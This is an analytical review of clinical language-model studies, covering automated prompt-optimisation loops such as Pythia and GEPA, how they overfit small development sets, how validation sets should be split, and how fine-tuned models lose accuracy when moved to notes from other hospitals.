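Between the first and last rounds, F1 on the validation notes fell from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain, and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath. Cagan and colleagues call this optimisation instability, meaning that continued automatic rewriting makes a tool worse. Sensitivity for brain fog swung between 1.0 and 0, and the prompt found no cases in rounds 3 and 6. In their account, the agents tightened the prompt to cut false alarms but lost true cases, then loosened it again, which made the prompt less stable and the swings larger.

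The scores fluctuate more than they decline, though, so the seventh round is a rather arbitrary place to take the final measurement. Shortness of breath had its best validation score, 0.76, in round 6, and a single rewrite then lowered it to 0.41. If the limit had been six rounds, the paper would have reported a tiny improvement for that symptom instead of a 45% loss. Brain fog peaked in round 2, at 0.44.

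The paper also says that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms. This is true of sensitivity, which dropped to zero only for brain fog, but not of F1, which fell 45% for shortness of breath, the most common of the three, and 17% for chest pain. Three symptoms with one run each also cannot isolate the effect of prevalence, because brain fog is the symptom that doctors describe most vaguely. A cleaner test would remove shortness-of-breath cases from the notes until only 3% remained and run the loop again. Repeating it over several random splits of the notes would show how much of each run's path was due to chance.

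Some of the gap between brain fog and the other two symptoms arises only because F1 depends on prevalence. A prompt that found 36 of 46 cases of shortness of breath with 14 false alarms would score 0.75. With the same sensitivity and specificity at 3% prevalence, it would score about 0.33, not far above the 0.25 for brain fog. This is only an illustration, since other combinations of missed cases and false alarms would also give 0.75 but different scores at 3%.

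### 95% accuracy with no cases found

In the two rounds that found no brain fog, accuracy was between 95% and 97%. The validation set had six notes with brain fog, which follows from the F1 of 0.058 for a comparison word list that flagged all 200 notes. A prompt that flags nothing is right about the other 194 notes, or 97%. A prompt that raises four false alarms and misses all six cases is right about 190, or 95%. So the prompt behind the 95% in the abstract was less accurate than one that flags nothing.

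CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary, attributes the collapse to the system's pursuit of better metrics and describes accuracy as the number that most systems optimise. That may be a fair warning about other systems, but Pythia's loop doesn't use accuracy. It uses sensitivity and specificity to guide its changes and also checks F1, and a prompt that found nothing in the development notes would have scored zero on sensitivity and F1. Accuracy could have misled someone reading the results, but the loop went wrong because it used only the development notes, and a prompt can find a few cases there and none in the validation set.

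With six cases, each one found or missed changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points. By the interval method that the FDA recommends, a prompt that finds none of the six could have a true sensitivity as high as 0.39, and one that finds all six could have a true sensitivity as low as 0.61. These ranges don't overlap, so the swings between 0 and 1.0 reflect real differences between prompts. Smaller differences mean very little, because a prompt that finds 30% of cases in the long run will find none of six about one time in eight.

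F1 also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The score of 0.09 in round 7 could mean that the prompt flagged 16 notes and got one right, or that it found all six cases but also flagged about 120 other notes. The first prompt would be much too strict and the second much too loose, so they would need opposite corrections.

### Steering the loop or choosing from it

Cagan and colleagues tried two extra agents as remedies. The guiding agent checked the scores after each round. If they had not improved, it paused the loop and instructed the system to try a different line of revision. The selector agent waited until all seven rounds had finished, then picked the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes. The table compares the F1 scores for both agents with those of the word lists and the last round of the plain loop.

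| F1 | Brain fog | Chest pain | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round, validation | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Guiding agent, development | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Guiding agent, validation | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Selector agent, validation | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Word list, validation | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The guided prompt for brain fog is the clearest case of overfitting in the paper. It had the highest development score of any approach, 0.47, but found none of the six validation cases. If the development set also had six cases, a score of 0.47 must mean that the prompt found four of them and raised seven false alarms. The difference is striking, but even here the numbers are small. If those four detections had been equally likely to fall on any of the twelve cases, all four would have landed in the development set about 3% of the time.

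Judging whether the guiding agent made overfitting worse requires knowing how much the unguided loop overfitted, but the paper gives development scores only for the guided runs. For brain fog, the prompt that the selector chose cannot have scored above 0.47 on the development notes, so its gap was at most 0.22, less than half the guided gap. For chest pain, the guided prompt scored 0.08 lower on validation than the selector's, and for shortness of breath the two tied. The evidence against the guiding agent therefore comes mainly from brain fog, the symptom with the least data.

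According to Cagan and colleagues, steering fails because it gives the system more freedom to overfit. Each time the guiding agent sends the loop in a new direction, the loop has another chance to find wording that happens to suit the development notes. The selector can only choose among prompts the loop has already written, which they say were produced "without knowledge of the selection criterion". Their explanation of why steering fails is plausible, and the same mechanism makes the best of several prompts look too good. The quoted claim doesn't quite fit Pythia, because the loop's rule for going back to an earlier prompt uses F1 on the same development notes.

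The group's two accounts of the guiding agent also conflict. The agent reduced the swings on the development notes according to the paper, but according to CLAI it pushed the system to flag more, sensitivity overshot, and the swings intensified. The final guided prompt for brain fog had an F1 of zero on the validation notes, meaning it found no cases there, which is hard to reconcile with a prompt that flagged too much.

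Developers commonly choose the best version after the last round. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) had small models rewrite their own instructions for dental notes. If no prompt reached the target within five rounds, the researchers kept the one that did best on the validation notes and tested it once on held-out notes. According to Cagan and colleagues, Pythia also chooses the best development prompt after its last round. A developer who skipped that step and used the last prompt would therefore suffer the falls from round 1 to round 7.

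The selector picks the prompt with the highest development F1, and it chose round 1 for all three symptoms. None of the six later prompts can therefore have scored higher than the first, even on the notes whose errors the agents were working from. Overfitting would have raised the development score, so the unguided loop's problem was a failure to optimise, not overfitting. The selector undid the damage by discarding all the later rewriting. Stopping after the first round would have given the same results with a fraction of the computation.

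Choosing a prompt by its development F1 does not generally protect against a collapse either. The paper describes the guided scores as the best that the guiding agent achieved, which for brain fog can only mean the best on the development notes. The prompt chosen by that score found nothing on new notes.

### The 331% gain over a word list

The paper's main result is that Pythia with the selector agent, using only the symptom's name as input, beat word lists compiled by experts by 331% on brain fog and by 7% on chest pain. The selector chose round 1 each time, so these scores come from the round 1 prompts.

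Cagan and colleagues call the bare starting prompt P0 and number the rounds from 1 to 7, and they don't say whether round 1 scored the bare prompt or the first rewrite. Their description of the loop favours the bare prompt, because each round scores a prompt before rewriting it. But they also write that Pythia "learned to identify cases" of brain fog from the phrase alone, which suggests at least one rewrite. If round 1 was the bare prompt, the result came from a large language model given the words "brain fog" and a note, and the agents contributed nothing. If it was the first rewrite, the agents may have helped, but measuring how much would require a score for the bare prompt, which the team could get quickly because it has the notes.

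The comparison is also weak. The word list marked a note as positive if any of its terms appeared, and for brain fog at least one term appeared in every note, so its sensitivity was 1.0 and its specificity 0. At a prevalence of 3%, flagging every note gives an F1 of 2 × 0.03 / 1.03, or 0.058, and flagging notes at random does no better on average. The 331% is therefore a gain over a tool that provides no information. Experts compiled the list from the medical literature and clinical documentation, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone tested it on the development notes. A test would presumably have shown that it flagged nearly every note, and someone could have removed the terms responsible. Pythia did use those notes, at least when the selector chose a prompt.

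An F1 of 0.25 is low. If the prompt found all six cases, it also raised 36 false alarms, so six of every seven flags were wrong. If it raised only one false alarm, it found only one of the six cases.

The other two comparisons are closer. The selected prompt scored 0.72 on chest pain, against 0.67 for the word list, and 0.75 on shortness of breath, against 0.79. With about 24 and 46 validation cases, differences of this size can come down to three or four notes. The model seems to have done about as well as a word list on symptoms with an established vocabulary. That is still useful, because compiling a list takes expert time, while a two-word prompt takes only the labelling needed to check it.

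### The better prompt in round 2

Cagan and colleagues rechecked the validation scores and found that the round 2 prompt would have scored 0.44 on brain fog, 76% higher than the prompt the selector chose. They conclude that development scores are a poor guide when each round uses only a few positive notes, and they describe 0.44 as approaching clinical usefulness.

That figure has the same weakness as the development scores, because it is the best of seven results on six cases, and the researchers could identify it only by looking at the validation labels. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured how misleading it can be to pick the best result this way. In 12 runs of prompt optimisation for detecting toxic text in several languages, it compared the prompt that the optimiser returned with every other candidate from the same run on 1,000 test examples. The best of the others appeared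 0.021 better in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for the group that the prompt served worst. After a correction for having picked the best of many, the advantage was −0.001, so the optimiser had not discarded a better prompt.

The brain fog prompts differed more than those did, so round 2 may really have been better. Its score fits only three outcomes: six cases found with 15 false alarms, four with eight, or two with one. In the first, it could have found every case that round 1 found with less than half as many false alarms, a real improvement. In the last, it could have beaten round 1 by finding one more patient. The two F1 scores alone are compatible with either.

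Cagan and colleagues suggest using validation data to choose prompts, combining several prompts, or learning when to stop, and CLAI says that the group is working on criteria beyond development F1. Using the validation notes to choose prompts would turn them into development notes, so the team would need a third set. Better criteria also can't make up for the lack of cases. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with a standard error of five points takes 64 positive notes, which at a prevalence of 3% means labelling more than 2,100 notes for each set. A hospital could search for likely cases and label those first, but a search finds plainly worded notes more easily, so those cases would probably be easier to identify than the ones in routine use.

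### No second hospital

All 400 notes, including the held-out validation set, came from one institution. Differences between the development and validation scores can therefore reflect overfitting, chance or a different mix of cases in the two halves, but not site shift. Cagan and colleagues list the single institution among their limitations and call for tests at several sites.

Prompts from different rounds would probably not transfer equally well to another hospital. A prompt that is only a symptom's name contains nothing specific to one hospital, although the model may still read another hospital's notes less accurately. The agents wrote the exclusions and descriptions in the later prompts in response to errors on one institution's notes, so those prompts could lose more accuracy at a second hospital than these validation notes showed.

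## Tuned prompts tested on another hospital's notes

Neither study of the Mass General Brigham agents tested a tuned prompt on notes from a second source, but Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) did in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*. They tuned prompts on case descriptions adapted from medical exams, then tested them unchanged on notes from University of Washington hospitals. Their models had to decide whether a text contained a medical error, rather than find undiagnosed patients. The prompt can overfit in the same way, though, because in both tasks a model answers yes or no about a note, and a program rewrites the prompt to raise the model's score on labelled texts.

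### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the optimiser of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, that Myles and colleagues used.

1. The developer splits the labelled examples into a feedback set and a selection set. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every selection example and puts it in a pool.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small random batch from the feedback set.
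3. A second model, the reflector, reads the prompt, the answers and written comments on what was wrong with them, and rewrites the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score rises, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.
5. When the budget of model calls runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set.

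The "Pareto" part of GEPA is how it chooses a prompt to build on in step 2. It keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one selection example, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of these at random, favouring those with the top score on more examples. GEPA can therefore build on a prompt that is mediocre overall but gets five hard notes right. In a test on four non-clinical tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that this rule raised the average score by 12 points over the starting prompts, while always building on the prompt with the best average raised it by 6.

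The pool also protects GEPA from the kind of collapse seen with Pythia, because a bad rewrite never becomes the only version to build on. The reflector has no access to the selection examples, so it can't write rules about them, but their scores still decide which prompts GEPA keeps. The final score on the selection set is the best of many, so it tends to be too high, as it was when Hu and Tang ran GEPA with only 16 selection examples.

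### Exam cases and hospital notes

The texts came from MEDEC, a public test of error detection built by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024). Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains one error in a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug, a next step or the organism named as the cause of an infection. The texts form two collections, MS (Microsoft) and UW (University of Washington).

The 3,360 MS texts began as questions from medical board exams. Annotators with medical training wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into each case description. In one text, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and his diagnosis is written as aortic stenosis, although the findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy.

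The 488 UW texts are real records written between 2009 and 2021 in three hospital systems. Each summarises a patient's conditions and the reasons for treatment. Medical students added errors to half of the texts by replacing a term with a similar but wrong one.

The MS and UW texts therefore differ in more than writing style. Each UW error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader can find it by looking for inconsistencies, while finding an MS error may require medical knowledge. The exam questions are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Ben Abacha and colleagues suspect this happened with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was right on 73% of the MS texts and 58% of the private UW texts, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on UW. Ben Abacha and colleagues also cite a survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported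 a mistake in it, so some UW notes labelled correct may contain errors that nobody planted.

### Gains on both collections

Myles and colleagues used the 2,189 MS training texts as the feedback set and the 574 MS validation texts as the selection set. They kept 597 MS texts and 328 UW texts for testing. The reflector received the right answer, the sentence with the error, and its correction. The starting prompt was the one published with MEDEC, and the models were GPT-5 and six open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The table gives the share of texts that each model classified correctly.

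| Model | MS, original prompt | MS, tuned prompt | UW, original prompt | UW, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.720 | 0.816 | 0.576 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.602 | 0.700 | 0.534 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.635 | 0.673 | 0.553 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.537 | 0.659 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.552 | 0.642 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.511 | 0.521 | 0.518 | 0.500 |

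The four largest models gained more on the hospital notes (UW) than on the exam cases (MS), although GEPA had tuned the prompts only on exam cases. GPT-5 gained about 10 points on MS and 15 on UW, and its accuracy on the two together rose from 0.669 to 0.785. If the prompts had fitted only the quirks of the exam texts, the UW scores would not have risen.

The two smallest models lost a little on UW. Myles and colleagues suggest that very small models may be more sensitive to over-specialisation, but chance could explain the losses. Those models were close to guessing both before and after tuning, and a change of two points is smaller than the standard error of a score on 328 notes, which is nearly three points. The smallest model also scored worse on the validation texts with GPT-5 as its reflector than with itself as reflector. The paper gives overfitting to those texts as a possible reason,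 but overfitting would have raised the score. A half-billion-weight model may instead be unable to follow a long prompt written by a much larger one.

Myles and colleagues describe their best result as comparable to that of medical professionals. Two doctors who tried a subset of the same test texts were right on 81% and 69% of the MS exam cases and 76% and 77% of the UW hospital notes. GPT-5 with the tuned prompt matched the better doctor on the exam cases but did worse than both on the hospital notes, a difference that the combined figure of 0.785 does not show.

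### Moving the cut-off

With the original prompt, the models flagged many correct texts as containing errors. Qwen3 32B flagged 76% of the correct MS texts. According to published figures, o1-preview caught 95% of the planted errors, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the correct texts. After tuning, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B raised far fewer false alarms and missed slightly more errors.

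The best GPT-5 prompt contains an instruction to be conservative and a rule that acceptable variations in practice are not errors. Neither is specific to exam questions, so both would help on any collection where the model flags too much.

Other lines are more specific. One names the bacterium that usually infects the heart valves on the right side. Another tells the model not to treat measurements split across lines as errors. Here GEPA fitted the prompt to a quirk of the development data, since abachaa's *MEDEC Dataset*, the download page for the collection, mentions unintended line breaks in the MS texts. The line is harmless on notes without that fault, but a similar rule about a local template could cause errors elsewhere.

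Changing how readily a model flags notes can raise its accuracy without making it better at telling correct notes from those with errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a different model on 300 MEDEC texts, 156 of them with errors. Under its original flagging rule, the model caught 97% of the errors and flagged 73% of the correct texts, for an accuracy of 63%. With a stricter cut-off on the same scores, which left the ranking of the texts unchanged, it caught 51% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct texts, and its accuracy rose to 70%.

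Myles and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from a better cut-off. A better cut-off is still useful, but the best one depends on the setting. MEDEC, where about half the texts contain errors, is unlike both a routine check of a hospital's notes and a screening programme where missing a patient is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Gains that vanished on 47 consultations

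Fox and colleagues mainly studied AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Companies often check these drafts with a judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges notice omissions, such as an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note leaves out. They built pairs of notes that were identical except that one lacked a single fact, and measured how often a judge scored the incomplete note lower. Ties counted as half, so a judge that guessed would average 50%.

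They used GEPA to improve two kinds of judge, one that checks the note for one fact at a time and one that scores the whole note at once. They split the data by consultation, using 45 consultations for feedback and 20 for accepting or rejecting prompts. They set aside another 47 before the search and used them once, at the end.

The fact-by-fact judge's best prompt beat the original by 5.2 points on the 20 acceptance consultations but scored 2.3 points below it on the 47 held-out ones. The whole-note judge's new prompt also passed the acceptance test, under a rule the team had fixed in advance, and gained 0.4 points on the held-out consultations. That gain is indistinguishable from zero, because the original prompt's score varies by about 6 points between runs on the same pairs.

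The 5.2-point gain was weak evidence even before the final test. The new prompt had done better in eight comparisons and worse in three, and eleven coin flips would split at least that unevenly 23% of the time. Fox and colleagues describe the held-out result as a failure to confirm an effect that the acceptance set had never established, rather than the reversal of a real one.

An earlier search in the same study used a development pool of only 22 consultations. Its winning prompt flagged two of the 22 clean development notes, or 9.1%. On the full evaluation set, it flagged 21.9% of clean notes and 23.0% of notes with an omission, so its flags barely distinguished the two. The false-alarm rate may not have risen at all, because two out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 28%.

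This prompt later turned out to be the best in the study. Its central instruction was to list every fact in the transcript and check each against the note. During the search, the judge had to answer with no reasoning step and within 1,024 tokens, so it had no room to follow that instruction. When Fox and colleagues gave the model a large reasoning budget without changing the prompt, it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean ones. The search had therefore tested the prompts under conditions in which the best one couldn't work, and no held-out set would have exposed that.

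This version flagged any note that scored below 10 out of 10, a cut-off that worked on the benchmark because more than 90% of its clean notes scored exactly 10. On real notes from three commercial scribes, only 56% of the notes in which reviewers had confirmed no problem scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44%. After Fox and colleagues reset the cut-off on those notes, the prompt again did better than the best ordinary judge, with half the false alarms.

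### Two smaller tests

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, the discharge-summary study, used notes from only one hospital. The agreement between prompts (median κ) was 0.70 on both the refinement notes and the held-out notes, and 0.65 on 5,000 further notes. The prompt search had little opportunity to overfit because it rewrote only one of the three prompts, stopped after two rounds, and rejected any rewrite that changed the output format.

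In the same study, replacing a small GPT-5.4 model with the full-size one changed the main reason for admission in the output for nearly half of the notes. Rewording the prompt for the larger model changed it for about one in eight. Replacing the model under a validated prompt therefore gives a hospital what is in effect a new tool.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two edited versions of the prompts tied on the 24 development examples, with only one more correct answer each than the original prompts. On 120 held-out examples, one version scored 5.8 points above the original prompts and the other scored 2.5 points below them.

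Even the better version's gain is uncertain. It corrected seven answers and introduced no new errors, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time. But it was the best of seven alternatives on those 120 examples, and correcting for the seven attempts raises that figure to about 11%. The similar gain of 5 points on a second set of 120 examples is stronger evidence, because nobody had used that set to choose the version.

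### Why one study transferred

| | Myles and colleagues | Fox and colleagues | *Measuring the sensitivity* | *More Debate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Exam cases, hospital notes | Consultation notes with planted errors | Discharge summaries | Public fact-checking claims |
| Examples for feedback | 2,189 | 45 consultations | 150 | 24 |
| Examples for selection | 574 | 20 consultations | The same 150 | 30 |
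| Final test | 597 and 328 | 47 consultations | 150 | 120 |
| Model that ran the prompts | GPT-5, and Qwen3 from 0.6B to 32B | One GPT-family model | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.5 Chat |
| Prompts tried on the final test | 28 tuned prompts | One per judge | One final set | Eight configurations |
| Test on another institution | Yes | No, but a later test on commercial scribes' notes | No | No |

Sample size explains part of the difference. A score on 574 texts has a standard error of about two points, so a ten-point gain was reliably detectable with GEPA. Fox and colleagues' 20 acceptance consultations supplied 48 pairs, which gives a standard error of around seven points, larger than the gain they were looking for.

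The gain also depended on how much the starting prompt left to fix. MEDEC's original prompt made models flag far too much, and one general instruction could correct that. The omission judges had no comparable fault that rewording could fix at the settings in use, so more acceptance data would probably have shown sooner that there was no gain, but not produced one. Model size seems less important, except that the smallest Qwen3 models could barely do the task with any prompt.

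Myles and colleagues used their final test texts most often, scoring 28 combinations of model and reflector on them. They chose each combination's prompt on the MS validation texts, so that choice didn't bias the test scores, but they don't explain how they picked one reflector per model for their main table. If they picked the one with the highest test score, the Qwen3 figures are slightly too high. GPT-5's result doesn't have this problem because its only reflector was itself.

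This is also the only study of the four with notes from another institution, but its prompts were tuned on exam cases. Those cases are self-contained and have no local templates or shorthand, so they contain few local conventions that a prompt could overfit to. The study is good evidence that general instructions still work when the source of the text changes, but weaker evidence that locally tuned prompts do.

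### Three sets of notes with three uses

Together, the studies support splitting labelled notes into three sets. The optimiser uses the errors from the first set to improve prompts and compares prompts on the second. The third is withheld from the optimiser, and the developer uses it once for the final score. All notes from the same patient or consultation should go in one set, since they share facts and wording. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) similarly keeps all research questions on a topic in one set, with 24 tasks for feedback, 24 for selection and 500 for the final test.

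That allocation suits a hospital with few labels. A small selection set may cause the developer to miss the best prompt, but that is better than having too small a final set to tell how well the tool works. Suppose a hospital has 600 labelled notes, a third of them positive, and the tool's sensitivity is 80%. The standard error of the sensitivity estimate is about 3.5 percentage points with 400 notes in the final set, and about 7 with 100.

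The optimization loop in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* scores prompts on what the researchers call a held-out evaluation set, then uses the errors from that set to rewrite the prompts, so the set is a development set.

The final test should also run the original prompt on the same notes, to show whether tuning helped. The developer can count the notes that only the tuned prompt classifies correctly and those that only the original does, and keep the original if the counts are close. The score that guided the optimiser can't replace this comparison. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) describes an optimisation score that combines correctness, penalties for different errors and checks on the output format. It recommends reporting ordinary measures such as precision and sensitivity on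 held-out records instead.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the prompt optimiser GEPA raised accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems from 85% to 91%, but the researchers caution that one successful run doesn't show that the next would succeed. A hospital that reruns the optimiser on its own notes therefore has to test the new prompt as well.

A second hospital that adopts the prompt needs two batches of its own notes: one to set the cut-off, which was the part that failed on the commercial scribes' notes, and one to measure the result. If the hospital rewrites the prompt because of a poor score on the second batch, it will need a third to test the new version.

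## Models fine-tuned at one hospital and tested at others

Myles and colleagues tuned their prompts on exam cases, which contained few local habits that a prompt could be overfitted to. Real hospital notes contain many such habits, and fine-tuning fits a model's weights directly to the notes, so it could tie a tool more closely to one institution than rewriting a prompt does. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven models on notes from one Colombian psychiatric hospital and tested them unchanged on notes from another.

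### Eleven models and 1,477 notes

The first hospital was the Clínica San Juan de Dios in Manizales. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist marked 136 psychiatric concepts in 2,000 of its documents, including guilt, hopelessness, delusions and disorganised behaviour. The team trained its models on 1,477 of the documents, used 165 for validation and tested on 358. It scored the 109 concepts that appeared at least three times in both the training and the test notes. A mention counted even if the patient did not currently have the symptom, so a screener built on these models would need another step to discard symptoms recorded as absent or as a relative's.

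The notes had to stay in a secure environment, so the team used models with open weights. All were general-purpose models without medical pre-training, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Aya families, and had between 7 and 70 billion weights. The team used LoRA to fine-tune each model to list the concepts in a document along with the phrases that supported them. For comparison, the team also prompted the original models about one concept at a time, either with instructions only or with up to five example phrases.

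At the home hospital, the models did far better after fine-tuning than with instructions alone. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each concept, so rare concepts count as much as common ones. With instructions alone, macro-F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.60, mainly because the models flagged too much. Mistral-7B found 88% of the mentions, but only 14% of its flags were correct. Adding example phrases raised the best score to 0.74, and fine-tuning brought all eleven models to between 0.75 and 0.86.

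Older methods remained competitive, though. A set of text patterns that the same group had developed from the same notes scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered. Fine-tuning also lowered the average F1 by 0.3 for one concept, TECAR, a Spanish abbreviation for electroconvulsive therapy, even though every test mention contained "tecar" or "tec-ar" and both spellings were in the training notes.

### What the models lost at the second hospital

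The second hospital was the Hospital Mental de Antioquia, a larger public institution in a different department of Colombia. The same clinicians labelled 309 of its documents using the same procedure. The table covers the 97 concepts with at least three mentions in both test sets, so the scores for the first hospital differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Macro-F1, home | Macro-F1, second hospital | Loss | Sensitivity, home | Sensitivity, second hospital |
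|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Aya-8B | 8 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-nemo | 12 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-small | 24 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
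| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Aya-35B | 35 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 × 7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

All eleven fine-tuned models still scored better at the second hospital than the same models did there with instructions only, so part of the benefit of fine-tuning carried over.

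At the second hospital, the models mostly missed concepts that staff had recorded, as one would expect if the models had learned one hospital's ways of describing a symptom. A difference in prevalence can't explain most of the losses, since sensitivity fell by more than precision in nine of the eleven models. The losses aren't overfitting in the strict sense, because the scores at the home hospital also come from notes that the models had not seen.

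In every family, the largest model lost less performance at other hospitals than the smallest. Across all models, the rank correlation between size and loss was −0.91. The exception to the trend was Qwen2.5-32B, which lost more than Qwen2.5-14B. A plausible reason for the trend is that larger models already recognize more ways of expressing a symptom and depend less on the phrasings in the 1,477 training notes, but the experiment did not test this.

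Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-70B both scored 0.81 at the home hospital but 0.65 and 0.77 at the second, so the larger model's advantage appeared only in the outside test. A developer choosing by the home score would have picked Qwen2.5-32B, which did worse than Aya-35B outside Manizales. The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable because F1 varies across concepts with a standard deviation of around 0.2, which makes an average over 97 concepts uncertain by about 0.02.

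### Different sections of the record

Part of the loss may come from the team's use of different sections of the record at the two hospitals, rather than from how the hospitals write. At each hospital, the team chose the sections richest in symptoms. Both sets included the chief complaint, thought content and analysis, but the Manizales notes also included the current illness and objective findings, while the Antioquia notes also included affect and sensory perception. Frydman-Gani and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have influenced the result.

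Performance can also drop sharply within a single hospital. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model at Nantes University Hospital to find social circumstances such as housing, work and smoking, using only the social-history sections of notes. On 400 notes about patients with tuberculosis or motor neurone disease, its macro-F1 was 0.79 on those sections alone and 0.40 on the whole notes. Precision fell from 0.85 to 0.42 because the model labelled text as containing social facts when it had none.

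The Colombian models missed concepts, whereas the errors in the French study were invented concepts, so the French result doesn't show that sections caused the Colombian models' drop in performance. Scoring the models on only the three sections that both hospitals share would help separate the effect of sections from other effects. However, a tool restricted to familiar sections would have missed 18.5% of the social information in Nantes, partly because some notes had no social-history section.

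### Training on invented notes

A model fine-tuned on patients' notes may leak private information, so hospitals rarely share one. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tried to avoid this risk by training on invented text. They took short phrases that the clinicians had marked in the Manizales notes, checked them for identifying details, and had Llama3-70B write new sentences around them. They added sentences about laboratory results and physical symptoms, and combined everything into 1,223 short documents. Fine-tuning Mistral-small on these took about four hours on one graphics card.

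The first attempt reached a macro-F1 of only 0.49. Llama often added symptoms beyond the one requested, and nobody labelled them, so the model in effect learned to ignore them. The team then ran its text patterns over the documents, which raised the number of labels from 3,440 to 5,427, and the score rose to 0.79. That was higher than the score of the same model prompted with example phrases (0.74) but lower than that of the version trained on real notes (0.86).

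Training on synthetic notes did not make the model more portable. On the 97 shared concepts, the synthetic version fell from 0.81 at the first hospital to 0.73 at the second, while the version trained on real notes fell from 0.86 to 0.81. Sensitivity at the second hospital was 0.68 for the synthetic version and 0.79 for the other. More synthetic text would probably not help, since 750 documents already gave 0.78 at the first hospital. The phrases all came from Manizales, so the synthetic text may have carried the first hospital's vocabulary with less variety in the surrounding text. The synthetic version still outscored three of the smaller models trained on real notes, and other hospitals can download it and tune it further.

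### Four American institutions

Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested transfer in one direction between two hospitals. Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025), in *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, searched notes from four American institutions for 21 social factors, such as housing and employment, at two levels of detail: whether a note mentioned the factor, and what it said about it (for example, whether the patient had a job). A fine-tuned LLaMA model did better than three older kinds of classifier. When it was trained and tested on notes from the same institution, its F1 was above 0.9 at the first level and above 0.84 at the second. Models trained on one institution's notes did less well on another's.

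The four institutions in the preprint *Large Language Models for Social Determinants of Health Information Extraction* (Keloth, Selek and colleagues, 2024) were Harris County Psychiatric Center, the University of Texas Physician Practice, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the Mayo Clinic. Documentation habits and the frequency of each social factor varied substantially with the patients, the type of note and the hospital. A psychiatric hospital and a general physician practice have different reasons to ask about a patient's home life, so a factor that is common in one set of training notes may hardly appear in another.

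The scores above 0.9 partly hide this because they are micro-averaged, which pools every label and lets the common factors dominate. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), a different Boston team from the one that searched notes for cognitive concerns, report macro-F1 scores for the same fine-tuned models of 0.53 to 0.84 across the four institutions, and 0.45 to 0.59 at the more detailed level. The models were evidently much weaker on rare factors, and a factor that is rare at the hospital where a model was trained may be common at another that wants to use it.

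In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models in a Boston hospital system to find social factors. Macro-F1 fell from about 0.70 within that system to between 0.55 and 0.57 on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess.

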